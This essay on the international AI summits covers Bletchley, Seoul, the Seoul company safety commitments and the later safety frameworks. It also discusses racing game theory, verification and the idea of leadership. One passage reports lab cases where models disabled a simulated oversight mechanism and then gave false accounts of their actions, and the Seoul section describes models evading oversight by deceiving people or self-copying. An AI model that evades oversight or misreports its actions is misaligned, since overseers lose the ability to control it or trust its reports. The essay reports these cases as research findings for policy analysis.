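# The International AI Summits and the Question of Global Leadership on AI Safety

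## What the summits are and what global leadership would mean

The international AI summits are meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern the most capable AI systems. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and each later one has been held in a different country. No treaty established the series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo from just before the Paris summit, describes an "improvised sequence of summits" without a formal structure. According to the memo, much depends on how quickly each host can organise a complicated event and get commitments from participants.

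| Date | Place | Official title |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi, India | India AI Impact Summit |
| June 2027 (planned) | Geneva, Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 |

The Geneva summit will run on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates expects to host in 2028. The United Nations, the G7 and China also run AI meetings, which are not part of this series.

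### Frontier AI and risks that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text and code, produce images and operate software, whereas older systems did one job. Because the best models keep improving, a definition based on model size soon goes out of date. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a Chinese-led body with some foreign experts, therefore defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Its definition also includes robots and "agents" that run on such models. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help.

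Very few countries build frontier models. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments requested at Bletchley Park. In 2024, the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models, a looser category than frontier models, and China produced 24.2%.

Misuse, where a person or a state uses a model to cause harm, is one of the two main kinds of risk behind the argument for international action. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Attackers also use AI to break into computers, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

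The other is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Researchers have seen small versions of this behaviour in laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems they reviewed lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems in use a year later.

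A state that acts cautiously on its own is only partly protected from either risk. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in many others, so the harm may occur outside the country whose government could have prevented it. Open-weight models make this worse because their developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that is roughly right, a government that keeps a dangerous capability out of its own companies' products may gain only a year or so before a foreign developer releases an open-weight model with a similar capability. Strict rules can also drive companies to countries with laxer ones.

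Coordination still has drawbacks. It limits what a government may decide for itself and reduces the number of different rules that countries can try, and the negotiations can drag on.

### Why two states may race when both prefer restraint

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back their most advanced AI work until researchers better understand its dangers or to race ahead. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is for each state, where higher is better.

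| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same ordering of payoffs for two governments that must either pause or advance their AI programmes at a public review date. Without an agreement, both advance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the dilemma differently, by setting a state's security equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is positive and measures the strength of the rivalry. A state that slows down alone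 therefore loses security immediately, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future.

Verification can change the result. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define it as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Say that A and B agree to hold back, and that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*. The other state then starts racing too, which leaves the cheat with 1 instead of 4. On average, cheating is worth

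4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is above one third. The threshold depends on how much racing alone is worth. If it were worth 10, the inspectors would need to catch more than 78% of cheats.

Inspectors have to detect a breakout in time because, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, no response can undo one they discover too late. Inspections also cost money and may expose secrets. The agreement improves each state's outcome from 1 to 3, so neither will accept inspections that set it back by more than 2. *Agreements Have a Clock* states more generally that each country will spend no more on verification than it gains from cooperation.

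Even good inspectors do not guarantee restraint. When *p* is one half, A does better by holding back if it expects B to hold back (3 against 2.5), but by racing if it expects B to race (1 against 0.5). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so somebody still has to get both governments to expect restraint from each other at the same time.

The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right model. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma" from the start, because racing is so dangerous that a state would not want to build the technology if it believed its rival would not. By contrast, in an idealised game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely end up better off than two who both take care if the risk of disaster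 is left out. Joint caution gives the higher expected total only once the maximum risk that a player can accumulate passes about 13%.

So the incentives for joint restraint depend largely on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. Governments that see little danger do not want joint restraint, so inspectors would have no agreement to protect. Governments that see enormous danger mainly need reassurance about each other. The prisoner's dilemma fits the cases in between. Shared scientific assessments are therefore worth taking seriously as diplomacy, since they can change what governments believe the payoffs are. The two-state picture also leaves out a lot, including the private companies that build most frontier models and the possibility that a third country could race while the first two hold back.

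It is an open technical question whether inspectors could reach a useful *p* for AI. Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal technical methods do not work yet, but they think physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the history of arms control as evidence that extreme shared risks can bring even rivals to cooperate. However, its survey of the field found little clarity on how to combine verification methods without creating new weaknesses.

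### Promises, treaties and kinds of dialogue

Governments have several instruments that are weaker than an agreement with inspectors. A declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration, is a text that governments endorse at a summit and that has no legal force. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul are an example. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home. The summits offer no example of a treaty, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is one, under which states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

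Legal force and verification are separate. States can sign a treaty that has no inspections, and a company can let outside auditors check a promise that no court would enforce. Weak commitments may also lead to stronger ones. Velasco and colleagues argue that the regular rhythm of summits turned early discussions into firm commitments, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI then built on those commitments. They are not disinterested, since one of them, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the scientific report that the summit series created, but the link to the European code is concrete.

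Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Official dialogue, or Track 1, is between governments. Semi-official dialogue, or Track 1.5, brings officials together with outside experts. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, involves outside experts alone. Only official talks can commit a state to anything. The other two let people try out ideas before a government has to take responsibility for them, but those ideas may take years to reach official talks, if they do at all.

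### What it means to lead

Political scientists have debated international leadership for decades, mostly in trade, money and the environment. Oran Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, distinguished three forms of leadership in how states bargain over new international institutions. Structural leadership rests on material power. For example, a country that controls the supply of advanced chips can offer access or threaten to cut it off. Entrepreneurial leadership means brokering, such as bringing the parties together and finding terms they can all accept. Intellectual leadership means supplying the ideas that others adopt.

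Young argues that much of the work of building institutions happens through the interaction of these forms of leadership. This fits AI, where the country with the most computing power, the host of a summit and the scientists who frame the problem may be different parties. However, Young was writing about individual leaders, whom he wanted to bring back into the study of international affairs. People who ask which country leads on AI safety tend to apply his categories to whole states, which stretches them somewhat.

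The economist Charles Kindleberger had a more demanding idea of a leader, which Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, traces to his 1973 history of the Great Depression. Kindleberger held that the slump was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States could but would not. He treated stability as a public good, which means that nobody can shut others out of its benefits and that one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. Every country is therefore tempted to free-ride, pursuing its own interests in the hope that others will provide stability. According to *Hegemonic stability theory*, all countries in a world of small and medium-sized states face that temptation, so the world gets too little stability. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer", by which he meant a dominant country that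 accepts more than its share of the burden.

Similarly, those who say AI safety has a leadership vacuum mean that no state or body is both able and willing to organise international action. Such action would provide public goods, including knowledge of what models can do, methods for testing them, warnings about incidents and, above all, a lower risk of catastrophe.

Kindleberger's theory has not held up well, at least in its strict version. Other scholars pointed out that a dominant power may run the system for its own benefit and force others to pay. Barry Eichengreen compared three periods of monetary history and found evidence for and against the theory. Cohen takes this work to show that a dominant power was neither necessary nor sufficient for the rise or fall of past financial orders. The political scientist Robert Keohane made the most damaging objection, which is that the logic of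 public goods does not require a single leader. A few states can supply the good together if the group is small enough for each to make its contribution depend on what the others contribute.

This last point applies to AI because the United States and China could form such a group, with each one's restraint conditional on the other's. The calculations above suggest how good the inspections would have to be. The absence of one dominant leader therefore does not by itself prove a leadership vacuum, since others may be doing the work, alone or together. Five questions help determine whether anyone is, and they apply equally to a summit, a UN process or a private meeting of scientists.

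1. Who convened it? Calling a meeting is the most visible piece of entrepreneurial leadership, and a state without a single frontier AI company can do it.

2. Whose ideas set the agenda? Intellectual leadership may belong to people who never sign anything, and it can outlast the government that first took up their ideas.

3. Were both the United States and China bound? In the strict sense a declaration binds nobody, so the practical test is whether both governments accepted the same text and whether it required either of them to do anything it would not have done anyway.

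4. Can anyone check compliance? Without some chance of detection, states A and B both go back to racing. Many governments are poorly equipped for this even at home. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker on verification than on institutions, and fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

5. Does anything continue between meetings? Kindleberger's stabiliser had to be at hand when the crisis came, and an AI incident can happen in any month of the year. A secretariat, a testing institute or a standing scientific panel would count. An invitation to next year's summit counts for much less.

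## Bletchley Park, 2023: the first summit

On 7 June 2023 the British government announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety. Its press release cited a warning from the previous week, in which dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was about to meet President Joe Biden in Washington and wanted his support. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), he also hoped for a global regulator in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the physics laboratory that European states fund together. He planned to tell technology leaders the following week that the UK should be the "geographical home" of AI regulation (Alliance News, *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation*, 2023).

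Sunak gave his reasons at more length on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said only the companies building AI were testing it for safety, and they were competing to build the best models first. He thought only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. But he did not want to regulate quickly, because he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted the government to learn to test the models itself, and had already put £100 million into a taskforce for AI safety. He also said openly that he wanted Britain to have a reputation for safe AI because it would bring jobs and investment.

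### A narrow agenda and a short guest list

The organisers limited the agenda to frontier AI and a few specialised systems that might have equally dangerous capabilities, and concentrated on misuse and loss of control. The UK government's introduction for the public, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), explained that other bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, were already dealing with misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs. The organisers did not want to duplicate that work. The narrow agenda also answered critics who had complained in June that Britain was adding another process to a crowded field. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) accepted that these efforts needed coordinating but described the summit's focus as distinct.

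The organisers planned for around 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused. About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and a few civil society groups. For everyone else, the organisers held online question sessions and four official events beforehand, with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute.

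The list of countries was varied. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts nine that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body for AI policy: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

### The invitation to China

Britain's relations with China were poor in the autumn of 2023. Police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* says China was invited despite such rows because of its status as a technology superpower. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor and fellow Conservative, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation.

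The Independent reported Truss's argument that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. She thought the concerns behind the government's earlier decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network should have applied here too. Sunak replied in his October speech that a serious strategy for AI must at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. In a magazine article described by PoliticsHome, Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, argued that the conversation had to include some countries with which Britain had "profound differences".

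The two sides were partly talking about different things. Truss worried that China might break an agreement, whereas Sunak mainly wanted a common statement of the risks, which would give China little to break. Her point about security is stronger where governments share details of what a model can do, since those details could help an adversary. The organisers divided the work roughly along these lines. China joined the general declaration, but only governments that Sunak called "like-minded" joined the plan for testing models.

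Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted its invitation, but cautioned that ministers would have to wait and see who came, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who asked for a greater voice for developing countries and wanted AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired one of the roundtables, doubted that the open-source tradition could continue for large AI models when nobody knew how to prevent their misuse. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes both men, whose differing views show that even the Chinese participants did not share a single position on AI safety.

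The extent of China's participation on the second day is less clear. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Wu attended closed meetings of government leaders, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time. The official list for that day's session on safety testing does not include China, so he may have been in a different meeting.

Afterwards, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought agreement with it impossible, and that "both were wrong". He was right about the second group, since China signed. But Truss had predicted that China would not comply, and signing a text that requires so little does not disprove that.

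### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Declaration on 1 November, and New Zealand joined almost a year later. The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In its central passage, the signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do, which made the risks hard to predict.

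An earlier passage covers more familiar problems, including bias, privacy, fairness and the protection of human rights. The signatories agreed that these needed addressing, but their specific agenda was for the frontier. It had two parts:

- to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them that keeps up with the technology;
- to develop policies in each country according to those risks, with more transparency from companies, better tests and more expertise inside government.

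The signatories also promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They said that developers of unusually powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

The signatories set no threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release. They did not require anyone to test models or report accidents, and they created no body to check what governments or companies do. The declaration does not mention military AI or open-weight models, although participants discussed open-source models at length. Even the commitments it does contain leave signatories room to opt out, since the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a short document.

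Both the United States and China accepted this text, but little in it seems to have required either to do anything it would not have done anyway. Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and China had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative. The Declaration's value lies more in what governments were willing to say publicly. Beliefs about the danger affect the incentive to race, so it matters that both governments signed a text that used the word "catastrophic", though perhaps not much, because signing required almost nothing of them and is therefore weak evidence of what either believed.

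### Testing before release, and two new institutes

A smaller group met on 2 November to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but no Chinese official or company. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to work towards common methods and, if they could do so securely, to share results with countries where companies would deploy the models.

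The Chair's Summary presents this as an agreement to "state-led testing" before release. In the statement itself, governments only "plan" to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and nothing in it allows a government to delay a model that does badly in testing. Perrigo (2023) noted in the Time article *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that there were few details.

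Some accounts also make the agreement sound wider than it was. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that twenty-eight governments, including China, had joined the commitment to test models before release. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that took part in the summit, but his claim does not match the official list. He seems to have confused the testing statement with the Declaration.

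Britain launched the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its first task was to have evaluations ready for the models due in 2024. Since Sunak had decided against early legislation, the institute needed companies' consent to see their models. He called the arrangement "privileged access" and presented it as a British advantage, which it was as long as the companies cooperated.

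Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced in her opening remarks at the summit that the United States would have its own institute. Sunak said he welcomed it. ITPro took the announcement as a sign that Washington was using a British event to advertise its domestic programme. BNN Bloomberg (2023) described Britain as the junior partner and noted that Sunak had needed Biden's backing even to hold the summit.

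The American institute probably helped the testing plan, because Britain alone would have had little power over the firms that mattered most. Under the statement, each government was to look after models developed in its own country, and most of the ten companies were American. The US government also had a legal tool that Britain lacked. As Cuéllar explained, Biden's order required certain companies to tell the government about training runs and test results for models that could threaten national security.

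Yi Zeng said at the summit that national institutes were not enough and needed to work together as a network. Governments later formed such a network. The two founding institutes have since changed their names.

### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak had also proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The report's mandate, set out in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), was to summarise the best existing research rather than produce new material. It would identify priorities for further research but make no policy or regulatory recommendations.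 Mexico is listed among the countries behind this mandate, though not among those behind the Declaration.

Bengio works with a group of academics who write the report. An advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries comments on it, and Britain provides the secretariat, which also collected comments from civil society and industry for the first full edition. The UK government maintains that neither companies nor governments influenced the content. This probably means that the scientists had the last word, not that the comments had no effect, since both companies and governments commented and the writers made changes where they thought them necessary.

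The report has come out in several editions:

- An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. It covered only general-purpose AI and had an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN and the EU, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*.
- The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Lewis Silkin's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a law firm's notice of it, mentions 100 experts, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.
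- Shorter "Key Updates" appeared in late 2025, between the annual editions.
- The second full edition, in February 2026, is the source of the findings above on open-weight models and loss of control.

The mandate does not let the writers tell a government what to do, although Lewis Silkin also describes the 2025 edition as a call for urgent action by policymakers, and some readers will take it that way. For example, the second Key Update found that the number of AI companies with frameworks for managing risk had more than doubled in 2025, but that it was uncertain how well those frameworks worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. One government could respond by requiring outside audits and another could wait for better evidence, without either contradicting the report.

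This restraint has probably helped the report survive. Governments that disagree about regulation can still nominate experts to the same panel, and a new host can welcome the findings without accepting a programme. But it also means that nobody can use the report to show that a government has broken a promise. The report does continue between summits, which is more than the Declaration provides for. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel.

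### The critics and the organisers

Weeks before the summit, critics were asking for a wider agenda, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners then signed an open letter to Sunak. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" dominated by big technology companies and were particularly concerned about the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to the news site nen.press. Cuéllar reports that some delegates at Bletchley Park also urged the others not to neglect bias, disinformation and lost jobs while pursuing catastrophic risks that seemed more abstract.

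The organisers denied that they were minimising those problems, and said that existing international processes and national governments were best placed to deal with them. That was a fair point about subject matter, since the Council of Europe, for example, was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. It was a weaker answer to people who objected to being left out, because the events before the summit let them comment on an agenda that the government had already chosen. Officials attached a notice to their *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* saying that the views in it were not government policy.

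In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, one academic argued that technology executives' conflicts of interest are too deep for them to advise governments on regulating AI, and that they could provide input but should not dominate the discussion. Sunak himself had similarly warned against letting companies mark their own homework. He then ended the summit with a friendly public interview of Elon Musk, who owned one of the companies in the testing session, which did not ease these concerns. Even the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, which judged the summit a very good idea and well executed, called the interview a silly decision.

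The organisers needed the companies to attend, because only they could give the new institute access to unreleased models. The testing was voluntary, so the companies gained a say in how much outsiders would see, but none of this proves that they wrote the agenda.

The complaint that the summit produced no rules is correct. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the Declaration would have no real effect on regulation. She saw more substance in the EU's forthcoming AI Act, Biden's order, and the G7's new principles and code of conduct. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* was harsher and found a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes".

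Sunak's defence was that governments had to understand the technology before they legislated. The Chair's Summary shows that some participants wanted to go much further. Several suggested turning voluntary commitments into law in due course. Others proposed that governments test models during training, or presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe. The participants left these ideas for later summits. Bennett's comparison also omits China's agreement, which Bletchley had and her alternatives lacked. Insisting on the EU's level of detail would very likely have lost that agreement.

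### What Britain could supply

British AI companies were tiny compared with those of the United States and China, so Sunak had little structural power to use. His main contribution was entrepreneurial. He offered a place and a date and took the political risk of inviting China. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, concluded in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak appeared to have survived the controversy. Britain also had officials who knew the subject. Velasco and colleagues think the early summits benefited from hosts with expertise in AI safety and warn that later hosts may have less.

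Britain also paid for some public goods. Any government can read Bengio's report without having contributed to it, and can copy the idea of a safety institute, as the United States immediately did. A medium-sized country can afford a secretariat and a testing team, so this kind of leadership does not need Kindleberger's single dominant stabiliser. Restraint by the leading developers is a different sort of good, which Britain could not provide by spending money.

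Cuéllar states that Carnegie had argued for the scientific panel and for a commitment to test models before release, and had advised on the institute. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, some of the intellectual leadership came from outside Britain and outside government. He also credits the summit with prompting other governments to act, citing Biden's order and the G7 code. His evidence is mostly that they came out at around the same time, and the G7 had its own process under Japan's presidency.

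Sunak did not get the larger things he had wanted in June, a global regulator in Britain and an AI version of CERN. He did secure agreement that South Korea and France would host the next two meetings, which meant that the series would continue but Britain would no longer control its agenda.

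## Seoul, 2024: the companies' safety commitments

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers and company executives met on the second, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. The hosts kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. They used "inclusivity" to mean sharing AI's benefits with developing countries and vulnerable groups.

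Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The full text, in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), commits them to little beyond cooperation. In an annex, they announced a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety, much as Yi Zeng had urged at Bletchley.

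On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement. They said a model could pose severe risks if it were able to help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out with companies and researchers where such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. Chinese officials, academics and companies attended, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China signed neither text. It had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

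The summit's main product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by companies about the most capable models. The two host governments announced the commitments on 21 May.

### The signatories

Sixteen organisations initially signed the commitments. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

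| Home | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, did not sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI safety commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found to be strongly similar to the international ones.

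Velasco argues in *The AI Summit Series* that a forum built around states, such as the G7 or the G20, could not have produced company promises of this kind. This is probably too strong for the Western companies, since the G7 has its own code of conduct for AI developers and several of the same firms backed a tool for reporting on it. Her argument is stronger for Zhipu. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine leading developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, found no report under the G7 scheme from any of the three Chinese companies it covered.

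### What the companies promised

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding and managing severe risks from its models. The full text of the commitments, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, sets out eight numbered paragraphs. In order, the companies promised to:

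1. Assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would consider what the model can do, how people are likely to use or misuse it and how well the safeguards work.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They would explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples and monitor how close a model was to crossing one.
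3. Explain which safeguards would keep the risk below the thresholds. These might include changing the model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights from theft.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. They would continue only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no safeguard could achieve that, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
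5. Keep improving their methods for all of this.
6. Give named people responsibility for the framework, and enough resources to carry it out.
7. Report publicly on what they had done, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.
8. Explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks and checking that the company follows its framework.

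The companies also affirmed existing good practices, such as paying or otherwise encouraging outsiders to report flaws and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

The fourth promise matters most because it is the only one that could force a company to give up a valuable product. But the same company chooses the threshold, tests the model and judges the remaining risk. Governments may contribute to the thresholds, again "as appropriate", but have no veto.

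The introduction further weakens the commitments because the companies reserved the right to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", so long as they explained the changes publicly. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so a company can argue that it may drop that promise and still be keeping the commitments if it publishes its reasons.

### How a threshold works at OpenAI

Companies had begun writing safety frameworks before the summit. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its 2025 survey of the published policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, quotes the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds for each kind of danger it tracks.

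For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It measures the help against what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021, presumably so that the baseline does not rise with each new model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

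If OpenAI's testers find that a new model lets novices do far more than they could have done in 2021, the model has reached the High threshold. OpenAI may continue to develop it under suitable security, but may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the testers find that the model can help an expert design a new pathogen, it has reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

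It is hard to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI judged that a version of its deep research tool was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before safeguards were added. The quoted wording doesn't put a number on "meaningful" or "sufficiently", so two careful testers could disagree. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of each danger, but OpenAI's leadership can override the group, according to the Future of Life Institute.

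Other companies set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's lowest threshold for these weapons depends on how much additional expected harm a model causes "at severe scale", while Meta bases its thresholds on specific scenarios, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex laboratory procedures. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. The ministers in Seoul hoped to develop shared thresholds, which would have prevented this.

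### How many published a framework

By about the time of the Paris summit, 11 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, including a draft from xAI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing policies, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other seven had published nothing that METR counted. The original 16 signatories had nine months to prepare, and on a generous reading, ten of them met the deadline.

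METR (2025) recorded that Nvidia had brought the total to 12 by March 2025. The total was still 12 in December 2025, when METR listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu still had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting its evidence in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

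The deadline probably made a difference. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks, and nine more companies had published frameworks by the following March. Some might have done so anyway, but progress stopped almost as soon as the summit was over.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025. This weakens the best argument for negotiating the commitments at a summit, which was that a summit could include Chinese companies.

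### What reviewers found in the frameworks

Some of the published frameworks leave out parts of what the companies promised in Seoul. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, while Cohere's set neither.

The most detailed review is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They carried out the review at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Some of the weakest areas were basic:

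- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.
- Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.
- For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

The reviewers graded companies against a standard proposed by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the reviewers, and colleagues, rather than against the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its Seoul commitments. Aviation also had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their comparison between companies is more useful. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score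 54%, three times the median, so most could do much better by adopting practices their peers already use.

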